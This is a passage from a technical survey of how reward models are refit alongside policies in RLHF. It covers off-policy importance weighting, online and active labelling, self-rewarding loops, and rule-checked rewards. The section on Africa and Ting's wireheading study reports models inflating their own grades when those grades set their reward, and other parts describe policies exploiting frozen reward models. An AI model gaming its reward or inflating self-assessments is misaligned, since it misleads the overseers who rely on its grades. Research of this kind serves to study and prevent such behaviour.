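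But discounting removes trusted labels along with stale ones. If each new batch takes 20% of the total weight and raters always prefer the apology, it overtakes the correct answer after three batches, as in the first help-desk example. We can't tell from the labels alone whether customers have changed their minds or the raters have become careless.

When the reference policy moves between rounds, the rewards from every round add up. Restarting each round from the original policy $\pi_0$, and using it as the reference, prevents this, so the best policy depends only on the latest reward model. An exploit that $r_1$ rewarded and $r_2$ penalises then affects $\pi_2$ only through the comparisons it contributed. The policy also cannot move further from $\pi_0$ than one round of training takes it. However, each restart discards useful skills that the policy has to relearn, and Wolf and colleagues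 note that this limits what further optimisation could achieve.

### Correcting old labels for a new policy

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) observe that once the policy changes, a reward model fitted to old responses has been fitted to the wrong distribution. Because new labels are expensive, they refit the reward model to the old labels.

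The reward model in the earlier example learned to prefer longer replies. Suppose people prefer longer replies only up to 200 words, and the reward model can only score replies as a straight-line function of length. The best line slopes upwards while the policy writes between 50 and 150 words, but downwards once it writes 300-word replies. In general, the fitted reward model becomes *inconsistent* after the first policy update, meaning that it doesn't approach the right answer even with unlimited data. This is because more data from the old policy brings it closer to the best fit for that policy's replies, not the current policy's.

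The argument assumes that the reward model can't match human judgement exactly. A model that could match it everywhere would be right for both policies. The assumption is reasonable for a neural network that imitates people.

The correction is *importance weighting*. Each old comparison counts in proportion to how much more likely the current policy $\pi_i$ is to produce it than the original policy $\pi_1$ was:

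$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected responses. The designers multiply each comparison's training loss by $w$. On average, the weighted loss on the old data equals the loss on fresh comparisons from $\pi_i$, so with enough data the refit approaches the best reward model for the current policy. Calculating $w$ requires only the probabilities that the two policies give to the old responses, which a language model can compute. Ackermann and colleagues caution that this doesn't guarantee that the policy itself will converge to the best one.

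#### The variance problem

The weights become a problem when the policies differ a lot. Suppose the original policy gave correct answers 90% of the time and apologies 10% of the time, and the current policy does the reverse.

| Pair | Number among 10,000 old comparisons | Weight | Share of the total after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | 8,100 | 0.012 | 1% |
| An answer and an apology | 1,800 | 1 | 18% |
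| Two apologies | 100 | 81 | 81% |

Just 100 comparisons now dominate the refit, and a few careless labels among them can change the result. The 10,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 152 equally weighted ones by a standard formula, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest weight and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a largest weight of 81 requires about 6,600 times as much data for the same guarantee.

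For language models, the ratios multiply over every token. If the current policy makes each of the 212 tokens in a pair 5% more likely, the weight is about 31,000. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001, which alone would reduce 31,000 to 1.01. They also cap the ratio at 10 before taking the power, so no comparison has a weight above 1.0023. A comparison that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely still has a weight of 0.90. The weighted refit in their language experiments is therefore very close to an unweighted one.

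#### Results without new labels

The method still beat ordinary training in every test. The table shows how often a gold model with 8 billion parameters rated each policy's response above a reference response. The corrected method's figures come from three stages of training, with the reward model refit after every 100,000 sampled responses.

| Task and policy | Ordinary RLHF | DPO | Corrected reward model |
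|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 43.7% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 64.8% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 70.3% | 79.8% |
| Short chatbot replies, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| Short chatbot replies, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 67.6% | 69.5% |

Only the top row averages several runs. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Total training time rose by 19% for the 1B model.

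It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. At each stage, Ackermann and colleagues also moved the KL reference to the latest policy, since the refitted reward model should be most accurate near that policy. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training scored 59.6%, moving the reference alone scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came without any change to the reward model. Their ablations don't include a refit with equal weights, which would separate the effect of the weighting from the effect of training another reward model. Moving the reference also removes the limit that a fixed reference places on the policy's total change.

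Weighting the old data cannot supply comparisons it lacks. If the original policy never apologised, the data has no pairs containing an apology to weight, and the reward model can learn how bad an apology is only from new labels.

### When to refit and relabel

Refitting the reward model more often doesn't always improve results. In the summarisation task, Ackermann and colleagues got better final results by refitting every 100,000 samples than by refitting more often. They suspect this is because the critic has to learn to predict each new reward from scratch and gives poor guidance until it does. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports no benefit from refreshing training labels as often as every 30 steps, although those labels recorded the model's own behaviour rather than human preferences.

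Waiting has risks too. In the counselling experiments by Baldo and colleagues, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60% within 200 training steps. The policy's score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69, then fell to 3.39. As a stopgap, the researchers had a language model inspect 32 responses every five steps and write penalties for habits the reward model seemed to favour. A second model applied the penalties to every response, and the benchmark score ended at 3.84. These checks ran in the background and needed no new human labels.

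A designer can also estimate what a refitted reward model will do before training on it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, sample responses from the current policy and score them with the old and new reward models. For a feature $f$, such as length, they predict

$$\Delta f \;\approx\; \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,\Delta r)\big]$$

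Here $\Delta r$ is the change in a response's score, $\mathrm{Cov}_x$ is the covariance across responses to the same prompt, and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the training. Suppose three responses have 100, 200 and 300 words, and the refit changes their scores by −0.1, 0 and +0.1. The covariance is positive, so responses should get longer. If all three scores rise by 0.5 instead, the covariance is zero and length should stay the same.

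Wang and colleagues fixed their forecasts before training a 1.7-billion-parameter model 54 times. They set aside two of the eight edits because replies grew until many hit the length limit. For the other six, they correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast agreed across starting policies, and their forecasts explained 82% of the measured response after 200 steps.

Forecasting the harm was harder. Over the first 30 steps, the forecasts ranked the edits almost perfectly by how much each would widen the gap between the reward model's scores and those of stronger judges. By step 200, the ranking of the artificial edits had reversed, though the ranking of real reward-model upgrades held. Forecasts from old samples therefore become unreliable as the policy changes, and designers should repeat them with new samples. Repeating a forecast requires only sampling and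 scoring, while a full training run takes hundreds of GPU-hours.

### What online labelling costs

Labelling continuously is the most thorough option. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared it with less frequent labelling. They used a policy with 9 billion parameters and simulated the rater with a larger Gemini-based reward model. Their periodic version gathered 25,600 choices at a time, then retrained the reward model and policy from scratch on all the choices so far. With 200,000 choices, this takes eight refits and about 4.6 times as much reward-model training as fitting once at the end. Halving the interval nearly doubles the amount of reward-model training.

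Their online version avoids the repetition by updating both models slightly after every 64 choices. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. The training signal in these methods is normally the predicted chance that one response beats another, minus one half, so a tie has no effect. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to this signal, so that a tie makes both responses slightly more likely.

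This policy never restarts, and its KL reference is a moving average of recent policies, whereas Wolf and colleagues found a restart most reliable. Continuous labelling may make up for the missing restart, because the policy has little time to move away from the responses the reward model was just trained on. Asghari and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The researchers also chose which responses to label. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted the winner of every pair. The rater saw the pair on which those predictions varied most. In one example, comparing two responses that both called a comment's sentiment "positive" would have taught the model nothing, so the rater compared "positive" with "neutral" instead. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the resulting policy matched one trained on 200,000 labels gathered in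 advance. The paper extrapolates from these results to project a thousandfold saving at a million labels.

### Which outputs to label

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) notes that the original RLHF method already used disagreement between reward models to choose which comparisons to label. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) applies this criterion to whole prompts. Several reward models each vote for the best of 20 responses. If the votes are split, the labeller judges a pair, and if they mostly agree, the reward models supply the label.

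The table shows the number of outside labels used and the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. SEA, an earlier method, selects informative pairs but not informative prompts.

| Policy | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.8% (64,000 labels) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
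| Llama 3 8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

The saving depends partly on which prompts are sent to the labeller. When Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts at random, the policy did worse. They use the reward models' own labels to train only the policy, because training reward models on their own labels can gradually corrupt them.

However, choosing which prompts to label by disagreement can miss errors that the reward models share. The models learn from the same comparisons, so they may all overrate the same apology. Their votes then agree, the labeller never sees the prompt, and the policy trains on the mistake. The designers might catch such errors by also sending the labeller a random sample of prompts.

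Researchers also disagree about whether to label pairs of responses that are nearly tied. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that these pairs are the most informative. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a comparison's information about the gap between the two rewards is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the first response wins. This is 0.25 for a tie, 0.105 for a two-point gap and 0.007 for a five-point gap. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) instead favours pairs with a large predicted difference in quality.

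AERO distinguishes two reasons why a comparison between two responses can look close. If every reward model gives the first response a 50% chance of being preferred, the choice is probably a matter of taste, and AERO drops the pair. If half of the models give it 5% and half give it 95%, the average is also 50%, but a label would show which half is wrong, so AERO keeps the pair. Dropping the matter-of-taste pairs improved results only slightly.

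Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated raters, who never tire and can't be swayed by a policy that has learned to impress people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes a test with real crowd-sourced labels on simulated control tasks. None of its methods for choosing comparisons beat random choice, probably because the raters wanted different things. Liu and colleagues review methods that choose the annotator as well as the comparison, since the value of a label depends on who gives it.

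## Reward models that learn from their own verdicts

Human labels are expensive, so some designers let a model produce the labels. A reward model can score the policy's latest responses and then train on its own scores. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024) introduced *self-rewarding* training, in which a single language model is both policy and judge. The model writes several answers to each prompt, grades them, and pairs the highest-graded answer with the lowest-graded one. DPO then makes the higher-graded answer more likely and the lower-graded one less likely, and the updated model grades the next round. Because the policy and the judge share parameters, every update to one also changes the other.

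### How errors feed on themselves

Suppose the help-desk reward model scores an apology 0.1 points above a correct answer, which gives the apology a 52% chance of winning. If the designers record the apology as the winner and train on that label, its lead grows, because the label records a near-tie as a certain win. Once the lead reaches 1 point, the predicted chance is 73%, and the next label again records the apology as the winner. If the correct answer had started 0.1 points ahead, the same training would have made the reward model confident that the correct answer was better.

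Training on the predicted probability instead of a winner avoids this, but it also teaches the model nothing. If the lead is $\Delta$ and the label is a probability $p$ that the apology wins, training changes the lead in proportion to $p - \sigma(\Delta)$, which is zero when $p$ is the model's own prediction. A reward model can therefore improve only with information that its current scores don't contain, and the methods that have worked differ mainly in where that information comes from.

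### Methods that improved the reward model

In their method, R2M, Huang and colleagues give the reward model extra information from the policy's *hidden states*, the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes a response. They had found that two responses tend to produce more similar hidden states when they have the same preference label, especially in the policy's deeper layers.

R2M freezes the large language model inside the reward model and trains only the final scoring layer and a small module that reads the hidden states. After each policy update, it labels the highest-scoring response in each group the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser, then trains on those pairs. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and to 78.6% with another. Before training, the module lowered accuracy to between 68% and 69%, so the reward model had to learn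 how to use the hidden states.

The table shows the results for summarisation with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, RLOO and GRPO.

| Reward model | Win rate, RLOO | Win rate, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 75.3% | 75.2% |
| Scoring layer retrained on its own labels | 66.9% | 67.0% |
| Retrained beforehand on labelled comparisons | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| R2M | 81.6% | 81.0% |

On summarization, plain self-labelling did about 8 points worse than no update, although Huang and colleagues describe it as effective. Their description fits the dialogue tests, where it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate from 28.4% to 31.0%, compared with 34.5% for R2M. Self-labelling may not fully explain the poor summaries, since retraining on existing labelled comparisons did just as badly.

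When Huang and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random noise, the dialogue win rate fell to 25.4%, so the states carry useful information. But they also give the policy a new way to affect its reward. Training favours any change in the hidden states that raises the score, even if the response is no better. The outside judges' ratings give no sign that this happened in these runs, though nobody seems to have tested for it directly.

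#### Choosing which verdicts to trust

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) select the labels more carefully in *The Flip Side of RLHF*. Their method, SAVE, adds an output to the reward model that predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. SAVE labels responses that score above this prediction as positive examples and those below it as negative. It discards responses that score close to the prediction, where the verdict is least certain, and loosens this filter as training proceeds.

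The table gives the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks, using responses from two different policies.

| How the reward model learned | 3B policy | 4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| More training on fixed comparisons | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Highest-scoring response against lowest | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| Group's average score in place of the learned prediction | 69.0% | 68.6% |
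| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| SAVE | 76.7% | 77.3% |

SAVE gained only about a point, and replacing its learned prediction with a simple average lowered the reward model's score by 7 points. Pairing the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses brought almost no benefit. Wang and colleagues explain that this pairing widens the gap between two responses even when both are correct, so the reward model learns superficial differences.

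In the SAVE experiments, R2M raised the 4B policy's length-adjusted win rate from 51.7% to 52.0%, while SAVE raised it to 53.3%. A fresh policy trained with SAVE's finished reward model reached 54.2%. R2M's gain was much smaller than in its original experiments, which used different models and judges. This suggests that its benefit depends heavily on the setting.

#### Assuming that the newer policy is better

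In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the policy's progress to label training data for the reward model. They train the policy against the current reward model and collect its responses from before and after the update. They label the newer response to each prompt as the winner and retrain the reward model on these pairs, mixed with comparisons that the original reward model labelled.

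The reward model's average on RewardBench, a test of reward-model accuracy, rose from 84.7% to 87.0% after two rounds. All of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. Accuracy fell slightly on ordinary chat, rose by about as much on harder chat, and ended unchanged on safety. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the policy, which was already relatively strong at reasoning and so produced better training pairs there. The improved reward model also helped a different policy, whose length-adjusted win rate was 46.8%, up from 42.0% with the original reward model.

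The labels are reliable only if the policy has improved. If the old reward model overrates apologies, the updated help-desk policy apologises more often, and Mutual-Taught labels those apologies as better than the earlier answers. To guard against such errors, Shi and colleagues restart each reward model from the original one, discard pairs in which the older response scores much higher, and stop if the new policy wins fewer than 60% of comparisons with the old one. But the old reward model decides both the filtering and the comparisons, so an apology that it overrates passes both checks. Shi and colleagues warn that overoptimisation may occur if the rounds continue without limit.

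### What the theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a version of the loop that is simple enough for proofs. The reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, and the KL reference is the current model. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{\,1+1/\tau}$$

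With $\tau = 1$, each round squares every probability and rescales them to add up to 1. If the help-desk model starts with 60% apologies and 40% correct answers, its share of apologies rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. If it starts with 60% correct answers instead, the same process makes it reliably correct.

Real training uses a limited sample of $n$ pairs per round and only approximates this formula. Fu and colleagues bound how often the final model remains unsure of its own favourite response. After $T$ rounds, the share of prompts on which it gives that response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

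$$\frac{1 + s_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{nc}}, \qquad s_T = \sqrt{c\,\kappa_0}\;\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives its favourite response on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log probability between a favourite and its closest rival. The number $\kappa_0$ is the average of 1 divided by the initial model's probability for its favourite, so it is large when that model is unsure.

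Fu and colleagues present the term $s_T$ as the effect of a poor start, which fades exponentially with more rounds. The definition of $c$ includes the initial model, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$ and $s_T$ can't exceed 1. Repeating the training can therefore at most halve the bound. The proof also requires $c$ and $\gamma$ to stay above zero in every round, so much of the stability is an assumption. For long responses, $c$ is tiny. A 200-token response with a 90% probability at each token has a total probability of about 7 in 10 billion. With $\gamma\delta = 1$, the bound then rules nothing out until $n$ exceeds 1.4 billion.

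The theorem's guarantee is about how confident the model becomes and doesn't cover whether its verdicts are correct, so a model that becomes certain it should always apologise satisfies it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds make the model consistent with itself and don't fit it to an external preference.

### Self-reward fidelity and its threshold

Whether the loop helps therefore depends on how good the verdicts are. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measure this with *self-reward fidelity*, the agreement between a model's scores for its own current answers and an outside judge's:

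$$\text{SRF} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - |o(x,y) - r(x,y)|\,\big]$$

The outside judge's score is $o$, the model's own score is $r$, and both lie between 0 and 1. With yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity is how often the two agree. The answers come from the current policy, so if the policy shifts to answers that the judge handles badly, fidelity can fall even if the judge stays the same.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered questions and judged whether its answers were safe. GPT-5, the outside judge, approved 89.9% of the initial answers and agreed with 84.8% of the model's verdicts. Three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding raised approval to 92.2% and agreement to 91.1%. When Zhu and colleagues corrected some of the model's wrong labels, approval rose further, to as much as 95.6%.

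They also lowered the initial fidelity by flipping some of its correct labels. With fidelity at 80.6%, GPT-5's approval rate was still 0.3 points higher after three rounds than at the start. At 76.3% fidelity it fell by 6.1 points, and at 72.1% by 13.3 points. At 17.0% fidelity, GPT-5 approved only 11.6% of the final answers.

#### The frozen-judge control

Wrong labels would harm any policy that trained on them, so these losses alone don't show that the loop makes errors worse. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which a copy of the initial model remained the judge. Both versions began with the same update on the same flipped labels, with no flipping afterwards. In both, the policy kept training and writing new answers. The only difference was whether the judge changed along with the policy.

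| Initial fidelity | Change after the first update, self-updating judge | Change after the first update, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | −1.6 points | Between −0.1 and 0 |
| 76.3% | −7.2 points | Between −0.1 and 0 |
| 72.1% | −12.8 points | −0.1 points |
| 67.8% | −9.2 points | −0.4 points |
| 17.0% | −48.8 points | −6.0 points |

Most of the damage near the threshold came from the judge's later mistakes. Starting from 76.3%, approval fell by 6.1 points overall but by 7.2 in the rounds after the first update, so the first update must have raised it by about 1.1. The flipped labels did not immediately harm the answers, but they changed the judge enough that later rounds did. The loss was smaller at 67.8% than at 72.1%, so the exact figures should not be given too much weight.

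Zhu and colleagues attribute the effect to the shared parameters. Normally, an update that improves the answers also improves the verdicts, because both tasks push many parameters in the same direction. But bad labels can lead to an answer update that makes the verdicts worse, and the next round's labels are then worse too. The researchers proved that a single small step can worsen the verdicts when the two tasks' directions conflict, but not that repeated rounds must end in collapse.

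#### How far the threshold generalises

The figures come from one model and one task. Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model, started with a fidelity of 71.8%. Three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding cut its approval from 88.6% to 45.4%, even without any flipped labels. It improved steadily only after the researchers corrected enough labels to raise its fidelity to about 80%, and even then the gains levelled off after one or two rounds.

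High fidelity also doesn't guarantee a useful judge. A judge that approved every answer would have agreed with GPT-5 on 89.9% of the initial 8B answers, above the 84.8% at which training succeeded. But it would have given every answer the same score, leaving no way to choose between them. Designers should also check whether the judge ranks good answers above bad ones.

Checking fidelity takes few outside labels. With 256 labels, estimates for the 8B model had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.7 points. That is precise enough to distinguish 85% from 76%, but less reliable for distinguishing 84% from 81%. The threshold for a new model and task is also unknown until somebody trains the model.

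Zhu and colleagues also showed that someone who controls only the training prompts can set off the decline. They tested two manipulations, which changed only the selection or wording of the prompts. After three rounds, the 8B model's approval was 74.5% with the first and 71.3% with the second, instead of 92.2%. With the first manipulation, approval initially fell by 2.5 points with either judge. It then fell by another 12.9 points with the self-updating judge but rose by 0.3 points with the frozen one.

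### When the grade is the reward

In ordinary self-rewarding, the model's grades only decide which answer counts as better, so training doesn't directly reward the model for giving high grades. The judge changes as a side effect. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested the more dangerous arrangement, in which the grade itself is the reward. They use *wireheading* to mean manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task, which is a form of tampering.

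Suppose a model chooses both an answer and a grade between 0 and 1, and its reward is the grade. If it always gives itself a 1, its return is $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Giving an honest grade of 0.7 at any step loses 0.3 points of reward at that step and gains nothing later. The best policy therefore gives every answer a 1, regardless of its quality.

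Africa and Ting trained two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, to do arithmetic, classify film reviews and summarise news. They compared three conditions. In the first, an outside measure set the reward and the model did not grade itself. In the second, the model graded itself, but the outside measure still set the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was its reward.

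On summaries, the 8B model that set its own reward soon graded itself at about 0.95, while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. With outside rewards, accuracy was about 0.20. The model's grades exceeded its accuracy by 0.92 when they were used as its reward, and by about 0.55 when they did not affect its reward. Some of that overconfidence may reflect the accuracy measure, ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary and so penalises good summaries that use different words.

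Grade inflation was much smaller, at about 0.20, on film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. On arithmetic, the other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades while still getting 75% of answers right, so a model can learn to exploit its grades without abandoning the task. Separating grades from rewards removed the incentive to inflate grades in these experiments, but Africa and Ting caution that a more capable model might still do so if it understood that people use its grades to decide whether to deploy it.

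### Removing updates that change the judge

The simplest way to stop a judge from drifting is to freeze it, but a frozen judge can't learn. Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise that reduces the effect of each policy update on the judge. They start with 16 fixed question-answer pairs, called *probes*. For each probe, they compute the log probability of the verdict "safe" minus that of "unsafe", then find the direction in which changing the model's parameters would alter this difference fastest.

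Let $\Delta$ be the parameter change that training would normally make, and let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular unit vectors that together cover the 16 directions. The method applies the change

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta - \alpha\,QQ^{\top}\Delta$$

The part of the update that would alter the probe verdicts is $QQ^{\top}\Delta$, and $\alpha$ is the share of it to remove. To a first approximation, every probe verdict then changes $1-\alpha$ times as much. If an update would have raised a probe's number by 0.4, setting $\alpha = 0.5$ reduces the rise to 0.2. The rest of the update is left alone, so the policy can still learn.

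The table shows the 8B model's approval after three rounds, from a starting point of 89.9%.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Manipulated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 92.2% | 74.5% |
| Remove half ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 91.9% | 85.2% |
| Remove all ($\alpha = 1$) | 90.5% | 85.5% |
| Frozen judge | 91.5% | 87.7% |

Removing half gave most of the protection while losing only 0.3 points on ordinary prompts, and training took 2.4% longer. Removing the same amount in random directions worked less well, so the choice of directions matters. The frozen judge did even better on manipulated prompts, though not with every model. With Qwen2.5-7B, it reached 79.4%, compared with 81.7% for partial removal. Three rounds are too few to show how well a frozen judge would work after the policy had changed much more.

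For Llama-3.2-3B, the model that collapsed on ordinary prompts, removing half raised the final approval from 45.4% to 84.4%. That is still below its initial 88.6%, so the method limited the damage but did not make self-rewarding worthwhile.

The method can't distinguish an update that corrupts the judge from one that improves it. Zhu and colleagues used outside labels to examine the change it had removed from the 8B model's third round. With manipulated prompts, 76% of the removed change (measured by its squared size) would have made the judge worse and 15% would have made it better. With ordinary prompts, 40% would have made it worse and 45% would have made it better. Keeping the useful part would require outside labels during training.

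Like other limits on single steps, this one doesn't cap the total change, because the method recomputes the directions from the current model at the start of every round. It also gives less protection to verdicts that differ from the probes. With safety probes, training on general-knowledge and science questions improved answer quality by only about 3 points, compared with 10.7 on the safety task.

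### Requiring agreement with earlier models

CREAM, a variant of self-rewarding that Zhu and colleagues also tested, compares how models from different rounds rank the same answers. It trains on the preference as usual when the rankings agree, but gives more weight to the reversed preference when they disagree, which cancels part of the training signal. This reduces the effect of a sudden error by the latest judge.

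After three rounds, CREAM's answers were better than those from ordinary self-rewarding in all eight combinations of model and prompt manipulation. With Llama-3.1-8B, approval was 80.2% versus 74.5% under one manipulation and 83.4% versus 71.3% under the other. On ordinary prompts, Llama-3.2-3B finished at 56.4% versus 45.4%, but that was still a large decline. Judges can also agree on a wrong ranking. If every judge in the sequence slightly overrates apologies, their rankings agree and CREAM reinforces the error.

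Another option is to take the rewards from a *teacher*, a separate copy of the model that is slowly updated towards the model being trained. Zhu and colleagues' Co-rewarding method either uses such a teacher or rewards agreement across related questions. A slow teacher filters out brief errors but eventually absorbs persistent ones. For example, a teacher that moves 1% of the remaining distance towards a fixed new model at each step is halfway there after 69 steps.

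### Comparing new answers with old ones

Self-rewarding can also stall because the two answers in each pair become too similar. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the preferred and rejected answers over four rounds of training Llama-3.1-8B. The gap between an outside model's scores for the two shrank to a ninth of its original size. When the answers are nearly alike, DPO's push towards one almost cancels its push away from the other.

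One solution is to use a method in which rejected answers can come from the initial model, which doesn't improve. For each prompt, the current model grades its own answers and the initial model's, and the lowest-graded answer becomes the rejected one. The method then trains a temporary successor and uses the successor's best answer as the preferred one if the current model grades it higher than the current model's own best.

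The full method had a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding with about the same amount of computation. Using the initial model's answers without the temporary successor gave 29.1%, so those answers account for nearly all of the gain. The benefit almost disappeared for the largest model tested, which had 70 billion parameters and rose only from 32.9% to 33.7%.

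The old answers anchor the examples, but the current model still grades them. If the help-desk judge comes to favor apologies, it gives the initial model's correct answers the lowest grades, and they become the rejected examples. The policy then learns the error faster because the old and new answers differ widely.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the self-judge with AutoJ, a separate model built for grading. The 6-billion-parameter version gave results similar to self-judging overall. The 13-billion-parameter version clearly improved both ordinary self-rewarding and the method that uses old answers, so a better outside judge still helped even with the improved choice of examples.

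## Tying updates to checks outside the loop

For mathematics and code, the outside judge can be a program instead of a language model, and a program's standards don't shift as the policy trains. Designers can use these narrow checks to correct a broader learned evaluator while it keeps adapting.

### Letting a rule choose the examples

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tried this on mathematics problems with known answers. Its rule-based checker, Math-Verify, extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with the reference answer, but often fails to parse answers in unexpected formats. Its 1.5-billion-parameter reward model handles varied formats better. The model takes the problem, the reference answer and the response as input and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

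Each training step updates both the policy and the reward model:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem and trains on the reward model's scores.
2. Math-Verify identifies correct responses, and the program picks one of them at random.
3. A helper language model rewrites that response so that it ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify doesn't reject the rewrite, the helper tries again.
4. The reward model trains to score the original above the rewrite, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

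The rewrite probably keeps much of the original's wording and layout, which may be how the updates stop exploits. If the policy discovers that a certain closing phrase raises its score and adds it to every response, the phrase appears in both halves of most pairs, and only the answer reliably differs between them. The method needs the policy to keep solving some problems. If none of the 16 responses passes the check, there is no pair and the reward model skips that problem.

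#### Why precision matters more than recall

Hong and colleagues tested Math-Verify on 1,098 responses, half of them correct.

| Response | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 345 | 204 |
| Wrong | 15 | 534 |

*Precision* is the share of accepted responses that are correct, here 345 of 360, or 96%. *Recall* is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts, here 345 of 549, or 63%. Low recall does little harm in Cooper, which needs only one correct response per problem. If 8 of the 16 responses are correct and each has an independent 63% chance of acceptance, Math-Verify accepts at least one of them more than 99.9% of the time. A false acceptance does more harm because it trains the reward model to favour a wrong answer, and the policy then trains on that preference.

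Math-Verify's rejections are much less reliable than its acceptances, since only 534 of the 738 responses it rejected were wrong. That is a good reason to build the negative examples by rewriting responses instead of taking them from the policy's rejected ones. Each rewrite starts from a response that Math-Verify could parse, so if it rejects the rewrite, the answer has probably changed.

The 96% figure also depends on how often the policy is right. Math-Verify accepted 2.7% of the wrong responses. With the same error rates, precision would be 72% if one response in ten were correct and 19% if one in a hundred were. A checker that works well on moderately hard problems can therefore mislead the reward model on very hard ones.

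#### What Cooper gained

Hong and colleagues trained two small policies on 10,000 problems and averaged their accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the frozen reward model, the Qwen policy's average accuracy fell by 16 percentage points. The paper calls this a 16% relative decrease, but the relative decrease is 29%. The true loss may be larger, because the five benchmark scores listed for that run average 29.2%, not the reported 38.9%. The policy's average reward jumped to nearly 1 as its accuracy collapsed, while under Cooper the reward stayed around 0.5.

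The updates did not damage the reward model, whose accuracy on the test responses stayed near 89.7% throughout. But the frozen model had scored 89.4% on the same test, and the policy still exploited it. This supports the warning from Liu and colleagues that an accurate reward model can still be a poor target.

Cooper beat Math-Verify alone by only half a point on each policy, and Hong and colleagues give no margin of error for these averages. To gain that half point, designers have to train a second model and run a helper. When a rule can check every answer, using the rule as the reward is nearly as good. Cooper would be more valuable where rules cover only part of the task, but these experiments don't test that, since the reward model was always given the reference answer.

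### A few true answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, studied how little checking is enough. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, using an evaluator that was not shown the true answers. The evaluator read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". In the main experiment, the model being trained was also the evaluator, so the evaluator changed as the model learned.

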